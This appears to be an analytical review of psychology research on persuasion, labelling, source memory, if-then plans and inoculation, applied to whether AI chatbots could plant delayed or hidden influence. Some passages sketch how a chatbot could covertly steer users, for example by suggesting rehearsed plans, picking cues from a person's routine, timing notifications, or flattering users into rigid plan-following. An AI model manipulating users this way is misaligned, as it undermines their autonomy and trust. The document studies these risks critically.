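In many experiments, people rate a text lower when they know an AI wrote it. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, review several that used vaccine messages or political arguments. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message do not necessarily match how much it changes their views. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators changed attitudes about equally, though the AI had less effect on intentions.

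*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) measured credibility and support in the same experiment. 3,861 British adults read a news-style article about universal basic income, and half the articles ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated them. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but support differed by only 0.022 points. Putting the label after the article favours a sleeper effect, but the effect also requires the label to reduce persuasion at first, and there was no sign of that. We can't tell from this experiment whether the article persuaded anyone, because everyone read an article and nobody gave an opinion beforehand, so there may have been no persuasion for the label to reduce.

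AI labels may matter more for images than for written arguments. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.14 standard deviations. One plausible reason is that a photograph serves as evidence that something happened, and the label removes that evidence, while an argument can be just as good if an AI wrote it.

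If a label does not make people discount a message, it suppresses no persuasion that could return later. The message's effect should then simply fade over time, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. This is still an inference for labelled text, because no experiment appears to have labelled text as AI-written and then measured attitudes again weeks later.

### Disclosures that do weaken persuasion

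Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduces its persuasive effect more than telling them only that it is an AI. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

Warnings about political bias have a smaller effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who first read a strong warning that the model was biased against their party.

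These disclosures are therefore partial discounting cues, and some arithmetic shows how large a delayed rise they could produce. Suppose that the influence of the purpose disclosure halves every week, as the cue's influence did in the earlier example of differential decay. The disclosure at first removes 6.8 of the 13.1 points that the labelled chatbot would otherwise gain. If the conversation's own effect halves every *h* weeks, the net effect after *t* weeks is

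13.1 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) − 6.8 × 2^(−*t*)

| Weeks after the conversation | Net effect in points, if the conversation's effect halves every six weeks | Net effect in points, if it halves every three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

A half-life of three weeks is more realistic for AI conversations. About 37% of the effect would then remain after a month, close to the share that remained in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The delayed rise would be 0.7 points, too small for almost any study to detect. Even with the slower fading, it would be 2.4 points, or about 0.09 standard deviations.

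The true rise may well be zero. Both disclosures came before the conversation, and in the sleeper-effect experiments early cues produced no delayed rise on average. The disclosures also made people argue back more. Someone who rejects an argument because they found a flaw in it has no suppressed agreement that could return, even if they later forget the warning that made them look for the flaw.

### How people remember a source

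Source memory is memory for where, when and how someone learned something. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, distinguish it from item memory, which is memory of having met the content at all. In the leading theory, called the source monitoring framework, people work out a source from clues instead of looking it up:

1. A person takes in a claim along with other details, such as what the page looked like, where they were, how they felt and what they thought about it.
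2. Later the claim comes to mind, perhaps with only some of those details.
3. The person infers the source from the details that remain. A memory of a newspaper's front page suggests the newspaper, while a memory of working something out suggests that the idea was their own.
4. If the details are too vague, the person relies on how familiar the claim feels or how easily it comes to mind, and may settle on the wrong source.

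People can also infer that they saw an AI label when there was none. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one a few minutes later. They knew they had talked to a chatbot, so a label presumably seemed likely.

Zindulka and colleagues tested source memory over a longer period. They had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each idea, using a chatbot for some of these steps. About a week later, participants had to identify which ideas and sentences they had produced with the chatbot. When the idea came from the chatbot and the person wrote the sentence alone, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both steps alone. For example, if a person would otherwise be right nine times in ten, they would be right about three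 times in ten. Participants also overestimated their accuracy.

The experiment tested people's memory of their own work, where human and AI contributions are easy to mix up. Remembering who wrote an article may be easier. The experiment also had no test on the first day, so it does not show how much of the confusion developed during the week. It does suggest that people can later mistake an AI's suggestion for their own idea. But forgetting the source matters for persuasion only if knowing the source had changed how persuasive the message was.

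### Repeated claims

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before. It doesn't require a discounting cue, so it could occur with AI messages that people never rejected.

Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, used the standard procedure. In their first experiment, 100 people saw 20 little-known true and false claims, such as that Bolivia has the world's largest lithium deposits, for 2.5 seconds each. They then rated the truth of these and 20 new claims on a six-point scale. About half the participants saw all the claims as statements, and the rest saw them all as questions. Repetition raised the ratings of statements by 0.87 standard deviations and those of questions by 0.24, though the increase for questions was not statistically significant. The standard deviations here measure how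 much the effect of repetition varied between people, so these figures look larger than the other standardised differences used in this field would. On the six-point scale, the average rating across both groups was 4.13 for repeated claims and 3.65 for new ones.

In two further experiments, with 560 people in total, phrasing claims as questions greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it. People first saw and rated the claims in the same session, so the results don't show how long the effect of repetition lasts.

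Psychologists usually explain the effect by familiarity, or by how easily people process something they have seen before. Relying on repetition is fairly sensible if true claims circulate more than false ones. Mattavelli and colleagues describe an experiment that reversed the effect. When people were judging fake news, they thought repeated items were more likely to be fake than new ones.

The effect is hard to prevent. According to the research that Mattavelli and colleagues review, it persists even when people know the correct answer, have been told that a claim is false, or can earn money for accurate answers. Explaining the effect and asking people to resist it reduces it modestly. Asking them to act as fact-checkers and check each claim removes it, but only for claims they already know something about. This limits how well users can protect themselves against a chatbot that keeps repeating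 an unfamiliar claim, because they have no knowledge to check it against.

### Corrected claims

A false claim can also keep affecting people's reasoning after they have read a convincing correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, compared correcting a claim with discrediting its source. They gave 292 people five invented news articles. In one, a researcher falsely claimed that a blood pressure drug also treated menopause symptoms. A gynaecologist then called the claim false, revealed that the drug's manufacturer had funded the researcher, or did both. After a one-minute puzzle, people answered questions measuring how much they relied on the claim, such as whether health insurance should cover the drug.

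| What people read | Reliance on the false claim (0 to 10) | Share of the claim's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 4.11 | – |
| False claim, unchallenged | 6.87 | 100% |
| False claim, source discredited | 5.17 | 38% |
| False claim, corrected | 4.62 | 18% |
| False claim, corrected and source discredited | 4.17 | 2% |

After the combination, people's reliance on the claim was indistinguishable from that of people who never saw it. In a second experiment, with 564 people, discrediting a person or a media outlet without correcting the claim left 30 to 44% of the claim's effect. Earlier results on discrediting sources are mixed. Ecker and colleagues cite one experiment in which attacking a scientist's honesty worked as well as challenging the scientist's claims, while attacking the scientist's competence had no effect. In another, discrediting anti-vaccine campaigners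 did not change people's beliefs about vaccines.

One explanation for continued influence is that people never fully work the correction into their understanding of the event. Another is that they recall the claim without the correction, much like the dissociation account of the sleeper effect. If the second explanation is right, and corrections become hard to recall sooner than claims do, people should rely more on corrected claims as time passes. A test after one minute cannot detect that increase.

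In the four-day-week experiments, the article gained influence even after the editor's note, which was in effect a correction. This is some indirect evidence that a message can become more persuasive after it has been corrected, and it may be a reason to repeat corrections. However, the note disputed an opinion about working hours rather than a factual claim.

### How close these effects come to a dormant belief

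The illusory truth effect is structured like a triggered response because it requires both an earlier and a later encounter with a claim. It also meets most of the tests for one: new statements serve as the control, many researchers have replicated the effect, and it can increase belief in claims that contradict what people know. But the response is only a somewhat higher truth rating, the later encounter is itself another exposure to the claim, and no effect appears between the two encounters. The continued influence of misinformation is already measurable a minute after a correction, so it would count as dormant only if it later grew.

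Both effects mainly concern what people believe. Ecker and colleagues also asked what should be done about the events in their articles, but the events were invented and readers had no stake in them. A change in belief may not carry over to attitudes or actions outside the laboratory. The label experiments illustrate this, although the labels lowered belief rather than raising it. Wang and colleagues' label made an article seem less accurate without reducing support for its policy, and Wittenberg and colleagues' "AI-generated" label made people believe a post less but left them about as willing to share it.

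## Laboratory experiments on if-then plans

An if-then plan ties a response to a cue before the cue appears. Unlike in the illusory truth effect, the response can be an action. For example, a student might decide that if she finishes dinner on a weekday, she will open her notes. Gollwitzer (1999), in *Implementation Intentions*, distinguishes such a plan from a goal such as "I want to study more", which specifies a result but not when to act. The student can forget about the plan until dinner is over, so the response depends on the cue and isn't visible before then. Most of the experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether someone else could give her such a plan without her agreement.

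### How a plan works

In Gollwitzer's theory of if-then plans, choosing a situation in advance keeps it active in memory, which makes it easier to notice when it comes, and linking it to a response lets the response start quickly, without further deliberation. Researchers have tested these two effects separately, often with very simple tasks.

To test whether plans help people notice their cues, Steller (1992) hid a simple geometric figure inside complicated ones. People who had made the simple figure the cue in a plan were better at finding it. In another experiment, participants repeated aloud the words they heard in one ear while trying to ignore the other ear. They did much worse when the words in the ignored ear described their planned cue. Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Midden had people set a goal of collecting a free food coupon, and some also planned when, where and how they would do it.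 The planners collected the coupon more often and were quicker to recognise words describing the planned situation. Their quicker recognition statistically accounted for their greater success.

Other experiments tested how quickly and easily people start a planned response. People who had planned when to answer racist remarks answered sooner than people who only had the goal of answering them. In a button-pressing task, a plan to respond especially fast to the number 3 sped people up about equally whether their other task was easy or hard, so the planned response seems to take little mental effort.

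Malzacher (1992) tested whether acting on an if-then plan requires a conscious decision. An experimenter insulted the participants, and some of them planned that as soon as they saw her again, they would tell her how unfriendly she was. In a seemingly unrelated task, participants read adjectives on a screen, and her face flashed for less than a hundredth of a second before some of the words. The planners tended to read negative adjectives faster after her face than after a neutral one, and they read positive adjectives much more slowly. Participants who had only the goal of complaining did not show this pattern.

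Malzacher's experiment comes closest to the popular idea of a hidden trigger, because the participants did not consciously see the cue. But they had made the plan knowingly, and the cue changed only how fast they read. The experiment comes from an unpublished dissertation, though *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) cites later published work for the same conclusion.

The planned response can also be a thought, or a decision to ignore something. Students did arithmetic while clips of commercials played, and those who had planned to ignore each distraction got more done than those who only had the goal of not getting distracted. Someone could presumably plan to ignore a correction in the same way. But these students wanted to concentrate, and someone curious about a correction may not stick to such a plan.

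### How large the effect is

Gollwitzer and Brandstätter's *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (1997) asked students to describe how they had spent Christmas Eve in a report written within the next 48 hours and mailed to the researchers. Half also wrote down in advance exactly when and where they would write it. About three quarters of these students finished on time, compared with a third of the others. In a separate study of students' own holiday projects, those who had made plans completed difficult projects about three times as often as those who had not. That comparison is weaker evidence because the students had decided for themselves whether to plan, and the keener ones may have planned more.

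Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.65. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, pooled 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66 on thoughts, feelings and behaviour, with behaviour at the bottom of that range. The table adds the overall average and two corrections for publication bias from The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry *Implementation Intentions*.

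| Tests pooled | Effect of a plan (d) |
|---|---|
| 94 tests of goal attainment (2006) | 0.65 |
| 642 tests, all outcomes (2025) | 0.36 |
| Tests of behaviour only (2025) | 0.27 |
| All outcomes, trim-and-fill correction (2025) | 0.35 |
| All outcomes, robust Bayesian correction (2025) | 0.15 |

The two corrections disagree because they rely on different signs of bias. Trim-and-fill checks whether small studies with disappointing results seem to be missing, and adds hypothetical studies to replace them. The robust Bayesian method averages many statistical models, some of which assume that journals favour significant results, and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. Its estimate is 0.15, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.22, so the effect is small but very unlikely to be zero. This estimate deserves more weight than the higher trim-and-fill figure, because trim-and-fill can miss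 bias that depends on statistical significance rather than sample size. The Bayesian estimate covers all outcomes, so a corrected figure for behaviour alone might be lower still.

The earlier meta-analysis, from 2006, had seemed free of this problem. Its published studies had an average effect of 0.65 and its unpublished ones 0.67, according to Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, a guide for product designers. Two of the same researchers later reported a much smaller effect, which makes the newer figures more credible. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026) also reports a small-to-medium effect, from 42 studies with 12,957 children. It is a registered report, meaning a journal accepted the method before the results were known.

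These effect sizes can be roughly converted into the share of people who act. Suppose that half of a group would act without a plan, and that people's inclination to act follows a bell curve. A plan with an effect of 0.65 would then raise the share who act from 50% to about 74%. An effect of 0.27 would raise it to 61%, and one of 0.15 to 56%.

Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found larger effects when people were highly motivated, when the plan had an explicit if-then form, and when people rehearsed it. Chou gives the average effect as 0.43 for if-then plans and 0.29 for other formats, and as 0.45 for rehearsed plans and 0.33 for unrehearsed ones. These are mostly comparisons between experiments, which may differ in other ways. If the differences are causal, a persuader would have reason to make people state the plan and repeat it, but this would also make the influence easier to notice.

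### Plans need a goal

*The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* (Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, 2005) tested whether a planned response still occurs when people have little desire to act. In the first experiment, 85 British undergraduates wrote down how many hours they intended to study on each day of the coming week. A randomly chosen group also wrote down when and where they would study. Among students with strong goals, this group reported studying about 1.4 hours more a day than the others. The difference was about 0.7 hours among students with average goals and 0.3 hours among those with weak goals, and the last figure was not clearly different from zero.

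A goal counted as weak if it was one standard deviation below the average, which still meant intending to study nearly an hour and a half a day. The experiment therefore compared keen students with less keen ones and included no one opposed to studying. Students also reported their own hours, and those who had written a timetable may have remembered following it more closely than they did.

Making a plan did not make the students intend to study more. A week later, the planners intended to study 2.70 hours a day and the others 2.96, a difference well within what chance could produce. A researcher who measured only attitudes or intentions after a conversation could therefore miss a plan that the conversation had produced. Asking people what they planned to do would usually reveal it.

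Evidence from health research also suggests that the effect of a plan depends on the strength of the goal. In a study by Orbell, Hodgkins and Sheeran (1997), among women who strongly intended to examine their breasts for lumps, all of those who had made a plan did so, compared with 53% of those who had not. Of all the women who had made plans, including those with weak intentions, 64% examined their breasts. A study of healthy eating by Verplanken and Faes found no sign that the effect of plans depended on the strength of the goal, but almost everyone in it already wanted to eat healthily.

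People also have to stay committed to the goal and to the plan. Seehausen, Bayer and Gollwitzer (1994) had participants plan how they would play some games, then tested their memory of the options they had chosen. While the goal was still in place, planning improved recall even after 48 hours. When the researchers told participants that they no longer had to reach the goal, the advantage persisted at first but was gone within 48 hours. A plan can therefore remain in memory briefly after the goal is dropped, but this is very different from producing a response weeks later in someone who never wanted it.

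The same researchers weakened the effect by telling some participants that they had the kind of personality that benefits from staying flexible. The effect was stronger among participants told that they benefit from sticking rigidly to plans. A chatbot could easily tell a user that they are the type who benefits from sticking to plans, and a user who trusted it might follow a suggested plan more closely.

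### Assigned, unwanted and forgotten plans

A plan can work even if someone else writes it. Chou describes a trial by Armitage (2009) in which people who wanted to drink less either received a ready-made plan or wrote their own. Both groups reduced their drinking, with no significant difference between them. The 2025 meta-analysis also found no advantage for cues people had chosen themselves. A chatbot could therefore supply the whole plan, as long as the user agreed to it.

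Agreement is harder to remove. In their second experiment, Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer gave some students a plan that conflicted with the stated aim of the task. The students solved visual puzzles on a computer and were told that accuracy mattered most, but some had to tell themselves that they would press the key as quickly as possible once they thought they had the answer. Before starting, everyone did a word search. For half of them, it contained words such as "rapid" and "sprint", which the researchers intended to activate a goal of working fast without the students noticing.

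After the speed words, students with the speed plan took 4.0 seconds per puzzle, compared with 6.6 seconds for students with an irrelevant plan. After neutral words the times were 5.4 and 6.1 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer conclude that the plan worked only when a matching goal was active. With about ten people in each group, the 0.7-second difference after neutral words could well be real, so that conclusion is too strong.

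The plan had its clearest effect when people had a goal that supported it, which is reassuring, but it is worrying that the researchers supplied the goal as well as the plan. If the result is right, a plan might affect someone who did not start with the relevant goal, as long as something in the situation activates that goal. However, the students knew about the plan, the delay lasted minutes, and pressing a key sooner had no downside for them. The result also depends on priming, a method whose reliability psychologists dispute.

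Legrand and colleagues (2017), whose work Bieleke and colleagues describe, tested what happens when a planned response becomes disadvantageous. In three experiments, 240 students had to pick a matching card as quickly as possible. One matching card appeared before the others, so choosing it was fastest, but doing so had an unpleasant consequence. The table shows how often students chose that card in the first and last quarters of each experiment.

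| Consequence of choosing the early card | Goal only, first quarter | Goal only, last quarter | With a plan, first quarter | With a plan, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing white noise | 74% | 60% | 72% | 70% |
| Having to press a key repeatedly | 73% | 63% | 74% | 77% |
| Losing money | 60% | 39% | 72% | 31% |

Students with a plan put up with noise and extra key presses that led others to change course. When the card cost them money, they abandoned it at least as readily as students without a plan. A persuader might exploit this tolerance for nuisance to get people to do small things they mildly dislike, but people are much less likely to follow through on a plan to do something costly or objectionable.

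Attention seems harder to control than action. In the listening experiment, the planned cue distracted people who were trying to ignore it, but the students who were losing money could stop responding. Heckhausen and Beckmann (1990) describe an everyday exception. A man who was planning to buy a magazine later thought through which shelves he would search, then found himself at the newsstand earlier than he had intended, though he did want the magazine.

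Existing habits are another obstacle. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer cite a meta-analysis in which habits predicted frequent behaviour in stable settings much better than intentions did. A cue that someone meets every day probably already triggers a routine response, such as walking past a shop without looking at it. In some laboratory tasks, a single plan has overcome such responses. For example, participants who planned not to stereotype old people no longer showed the usual automatic stereotypes. But they had adopted that goal and knew about the plan, so the experiment does not show that a suggestion they had not accepted would have the same effect.

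There is less evidence on forgotten plans. Gollwitzer reports that the benefit of planning when to take a vitamin pill lasted for three weeks, but people who take a pill every day regularly practice following the plan. None of these experiments separately tests people who have forgotten a plan to see whether its cue still affects them. People can also act on a plan without a conscious decision and still know that the plan exists. Drivers, for example, need little thought to move off when a traffic light turns green, but they know what the light means and can choose to stay where they are.

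To test unwitting binding directly, researchers would have a chatbot slip a pairing of cue and response into a conversation about something else, then present the cue weeks later, using the same four groups as in the earlier party logo example. They would also need to check that participants had not wanted to act and could not recall the pairing. No published experiment appears to have done this. Existing research shows that people can tie their own actions to a cue, and that others can help them do it, but it gives little support to the idea that someone else can create such a tie without their knowledge or against their wishes.

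### A worked example of a suggested plan

Even when people are willing, a suggested plan can fail at several points. Suppose that a chatbot suggests a plan to 1,000 people and 30% of them accept it. Half of those 300 people still hold the plan when it matters, and 60% of the remaining 150 meet the cue. Among these 90 people, the plan raises the share who act by 20 percentage points, which means 18 extra actions. In the whole group, the effect is

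0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 20 = 1.8 percentage points

All four numbers are invented. A rise of 20 points is fairly generous, since it corresponds to about d = 0.5 if half the people would act anyway. But the averages in the meta-analyses include people who ignored or forgot their plans, so the effect should be larger among people who kept the plan and met the cue. The next table shows what happens when parts of the chain change.

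| Change to the example | Overall effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Everyone accepts the plan | 6.0 |
| Everyone who accepts the plan still holds it later | 3.6 |
| Everyone who holds the plan meets the cue | 3.0 |
| The response rises by 30 points instead of 20 | 2.7 |
| 60% accept, 80% of them still hold it, and all of those meet the cue | 9.6 |
| The plan has no effect because people do not want to act | 0.0 |

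An AI conversation could plausibly strengthen the first link. A chatbot can ask what someone already wants, suggest a plan that fits, and revise it if the person objects. Having the person repeat the plan in if-then form might strengthen their memory of it and their response. This would work best with people who already agree with the aim, much as the AI in the petition experiments got most of its signatures from people who already supported the cause.

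An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could mention the plan again before the person forgets it. If it knew the person's routine, it could choose a cue that they were almost certain to meet. It could also supply the cue itself by sending a notification at the right moment. Each of these steps makes the effect larger but less dormant, because a reminder might prompt the action even without the plan.

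The case in the last row of the table, where people do not want to act, is the hardest to change. The chatbot first has to persuade them, and that would normally show up in their attitudes or intentions straight away. Plans might still help newly persuaded people to follow through, since Webb and Sheeran found that intentions change more than behaviour does.

An effect of 1.8 percentage points could matter in a close election, but it would be hard to detect. If about half the people would act anyway, an experiment would need roughly 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A persuader would often do better to ask for immediate action. In the petition experiments, AI conversations had an immediate effect about ten times as large, although signing a petition takes little effort. A plan is more useful when the action has to wait, as with voting on a fixed day.

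## Laboratory experiments on inoculation and how long it lasts

An inoculating message warns people of a coming argument and refutes a weak form of it, so that they resist the full argument when they meet it. That argument is the cue for their resistance, and until they meet it, they may seem no different from anyone else. An if-then plan does little for someone who doesn't want to carry it out. Inoculation requires less willingness, because people only have to keep believing what they already believe.

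### Truisms under attack

William McGuire, an American psychologist, developed inoculation theory around 1960 by analogy with vaccines. He reasoned that people are confident in truisms, such as the advice to brush one's teeth after every meal, but have no practice defending them because they seldom hear anyone dispute them. Someone raised in a germ-free room has little immunity for a similar reason. A small dose of the opposing arguments should prompt people to build a defence.

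An inoculating message usually has three parts. It warns people that someone may attack their belief, which gives them a reason to prepare. It then presents a weakened counterargument, so they know what the attack will look like, and refutes it, so they know how to answer. The warning may have some effect by itself. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, note that persuasion researchers usually hide a coming appeal from participants to get the largest possible change in attitudes.

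McGuire and Papageorgis compared two ways of defending truisms in a 1961 experiment. Arguments for a truism gave students little protection against a later attack on it, but counterarguments presented with their refutations gave considerable protection. McGuire then tested the two defences separately and together in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961). He had 168 students read 600-word passages about four health truisms and underline the main point of each paragraph, supposedly as a test of analytical ability. The table gives their average belief in the truisms on a 15-point scale when the defence came before the attack.

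| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments, then refutation | 12.40 | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutation, then supporting arguments | 12.85 | 11.35 | 11.19 |

These results include the four groups needed to test for a conditional effect. Without an attack, students who had read only the refutation believed the truism no more strongly than students who had read nothing. (Their average was lower, but it comes from only about 24 students.) The attack lowered undefended students' average belief by 2.50 points, and students who had read the refutation before the attack averaged 2.22 points higher than the undefended students who were attacked. Anyone who measured beliefs only before the attack would have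 concluded that supporting arguments worked and refutation didn't, the reverse of the result after the attack. McGuire called this "latent resistance".

However, the refutation did not protect students against new arguments unless they had also read supporting arguments. It worked equally well whether students read it before or after the attack. Because the whole experiment took place in one two-hour session, it cannot show whether latent resistance lasts.

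McGuire suspected that some of the resistance from inoculation would grow over time. In two earlier experiments, which left two days or a week between defence and attack, refuting some arguments had also protected people against new ones. He proposed that hearing counterarguments unsettles people and prompts them to look for support for their beliefs, which takes time. Resistance to new arguments should therefore rise at first and fade later. This would be a delayed effect as well as a conditional one, but his evidence came from comparing separate experiments.

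### Fading and boosters

Later research confirmed that inoculation also works for beliefs that are not truisms. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found an average advantage over no message of d = 0.43. Much of the newer work concerns misinformation, and many of the messages it tests teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of refuting one argument. In the online game Bad News, for example, players gain followers by spreading invented stories and learn six techniques, such as impersonating someone or stirring up outrage. Short videos teach similar lessons, and some have run as YouTube advertisements.

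In 2021, Maertens and colleagues published experiments that compared people who had played Bad News with people who had played Tetris. In one, which began with 151 people, the researchers tested participants at regular intervals, and the Bad News players still rated fake headlines as less reliable three months later. In another, which began with 194 people, there were no tests in between, and the effect was no longer significant after two months. Regular testing may have helped the effect last.

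*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with five preregistered experiments on 11,759 people. Eight or nine days after the inoculation, some participants also received a booster, a reminder meant to restore the effect. The table gives the advantage of inoculated participants over people who had no inoculation, in standard deviations.

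| Inoculation | Right after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text experiment had 1,825 participants, the game experiment had 674, and 2,220 people took the video test after 29 days. Each experiment measured a different outcome, so the rows show how quickly each effect faded but not which method works best.

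The effect of the inoculation text is also less conditional than the effect McGuire found. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, then read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. The average estimate fell from 84.3% to 79.5% without inoculation, but rose from 84.7% to 92.1% with it. Because the inoculated group's estimates rose despite the petition, the text must have raised them directly as well as weakening the petition's effect. This direct effect is ordinary persuasion, which a researcher could have detected immediately.

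About half of the text's effect disappeared in the first eight days, and roughly a quarter of the remainder over the next three weeks. Forgetting usually follows this pattern, whereas McGuire predicted that the effect would grow at first. The first follow-up in the text and game experiments came after more than a week, so they could have missed a brief rise in the first few days. But these results give a persuader no reason to expect an effect that strengthens over a month.

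Maertens and colleagues attribute the fading mainly to memory. Reading the climate text a second time raised recall of it at 29 days by 0.74 standard deviations, compared with reading it once, but did not make people more motivated to resist misinformation. People who remembered more of an inoculation also tended to resist misinformation better. The video boosters give a less tidy picture:

| Second video, nine days after the first | Gain in recall (d) | Advantage in spotting manipulation after 29 days (d) |
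|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.23 |
| A warning about the threat of misinformation | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| The first video again | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| A reminder of how to spot the technique | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Seeing the first video again improved recall the most but added almost nothing to the effect, so recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the confidence intervals for the last two boosters overlap, and some of the difference between them may be due to chance. With the reminder, the effect after 29 days was larger than the original 0.30. Researchers who overlooked the second video could mistake this for a delayed gain.

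If memory matters as much as Maertens and colleagues think, inoculation is a poor way to influence people who no longer remember it. An assistant could supply reminders, as with if-then plans, but they would make the influence easier to notice.

### Better judgement or more distrust

People who rate false headlines as less reliable after training may have become better at telling true news from false, or they may simply distrust all news more. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on wartime radar operators, separates the two. Discernment is the ability to tell true items from false ones, and response bias is a general tendency to call everything true or everything false. An invented example with 100 true and 100 false headlines shows why the distinction matters:

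| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Correct judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 40 | 130 |
| After training that improves discernment | 70 | 26 | 144 |
| After training that only adds distrust | 55 | 26 | 129 |

Both kinds of training reduce belief in false headlines by the same amount, so results for false headlines alone cannot distinguish them. Outside the laboratory, most news that people see is true, which makes added distrust harmful. In a feed with 95 true headlines and 5 false ones, it would lead someone to reject about 14 more true headlines but less than one more false one.

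Subtracting average belief in false headlines from average belief in true ones does not solve the problem, because this difference can change when discernment has not, as Higham and others show in a separate article on measurement. Suppose people believe 98 of 100 famous true headlines and 50 of 100 false ones. Under the theory's usual bell-curve assumptions, a moderate rise in distrust would lower these numbers to about 94 and 31. The gap would look like better judgement, but it would have grown from 48 to 63 headlines only because belief in the true ones started near the maximum.

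*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the published game experiments with this method. In all but two of the Bad News data sets, players became more distrustful but no more discerning. One exception was an online study with over 14,000 players, in which the true headlines were so well known that almost everyone believed them from the start. The other was a study of 1,002 Indian adults, whose discernment improved by 0.45. They all rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier.

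*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) tested that explanation by swapping the two sets for about half of 150 Indian participants. Discernment did not improve (d = 0.04). The paper's summary of earlier results also makes it less clear what lasted for three months in the 2021 experiments. Right after the game, players in the first of those experiments were much more distrustful (a change of 1.40), but their discernment had changed by only 0.12, which was not significant.

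*Mixed news about the Bad News Game* reports that four research teams repeated an earlier Bad News experiment with more true tweets, and found that playing the game reduced belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as in false ones.

Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos both improved discernment without adding distrust. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 people, reports the opposite for inoculation and media literacy training. It also reports that discernment improved after three to four weeks, along with greater distrust. This would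 be a delayed gain, but it comes from a supplementary analysis and conflicts with the steady fading that Maertens and colleagues measured.

All 33 experiments in the favourable analysis came from one extended research group, and the psychologist Tom Stafford suggests in *Helping people spot misinformation* that they might share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise. A large sample would not correct such a flaw. An older meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also favours inoculation, finding that it lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 and raised that of accurate information by 0.20. However, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about the meta-analysis's methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a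 Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, and its authors have since clarified that they included studies without random assignment.

Differences between the materials may explain some of the disagreement. In one experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues list, distrust rose by 0.35 among people who only played Bad News and by 0.16 among those who also did exercises with feedback. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better (by 0.11) at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action and left their judgement of true statements about the same. Perhaps Bad News alone mostly adds distrust, while some other training slightly improves discernment.

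Either result might not carry over to everyday reading. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, note that inoculated people recognise manipulation techniques when researchers ask them to, but that it is less clear whether they do so unprompted. This matters for conditional effects because it suggests that the researcher's question is part of the cue in many experiments.

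### Preparing people to reject accurate information

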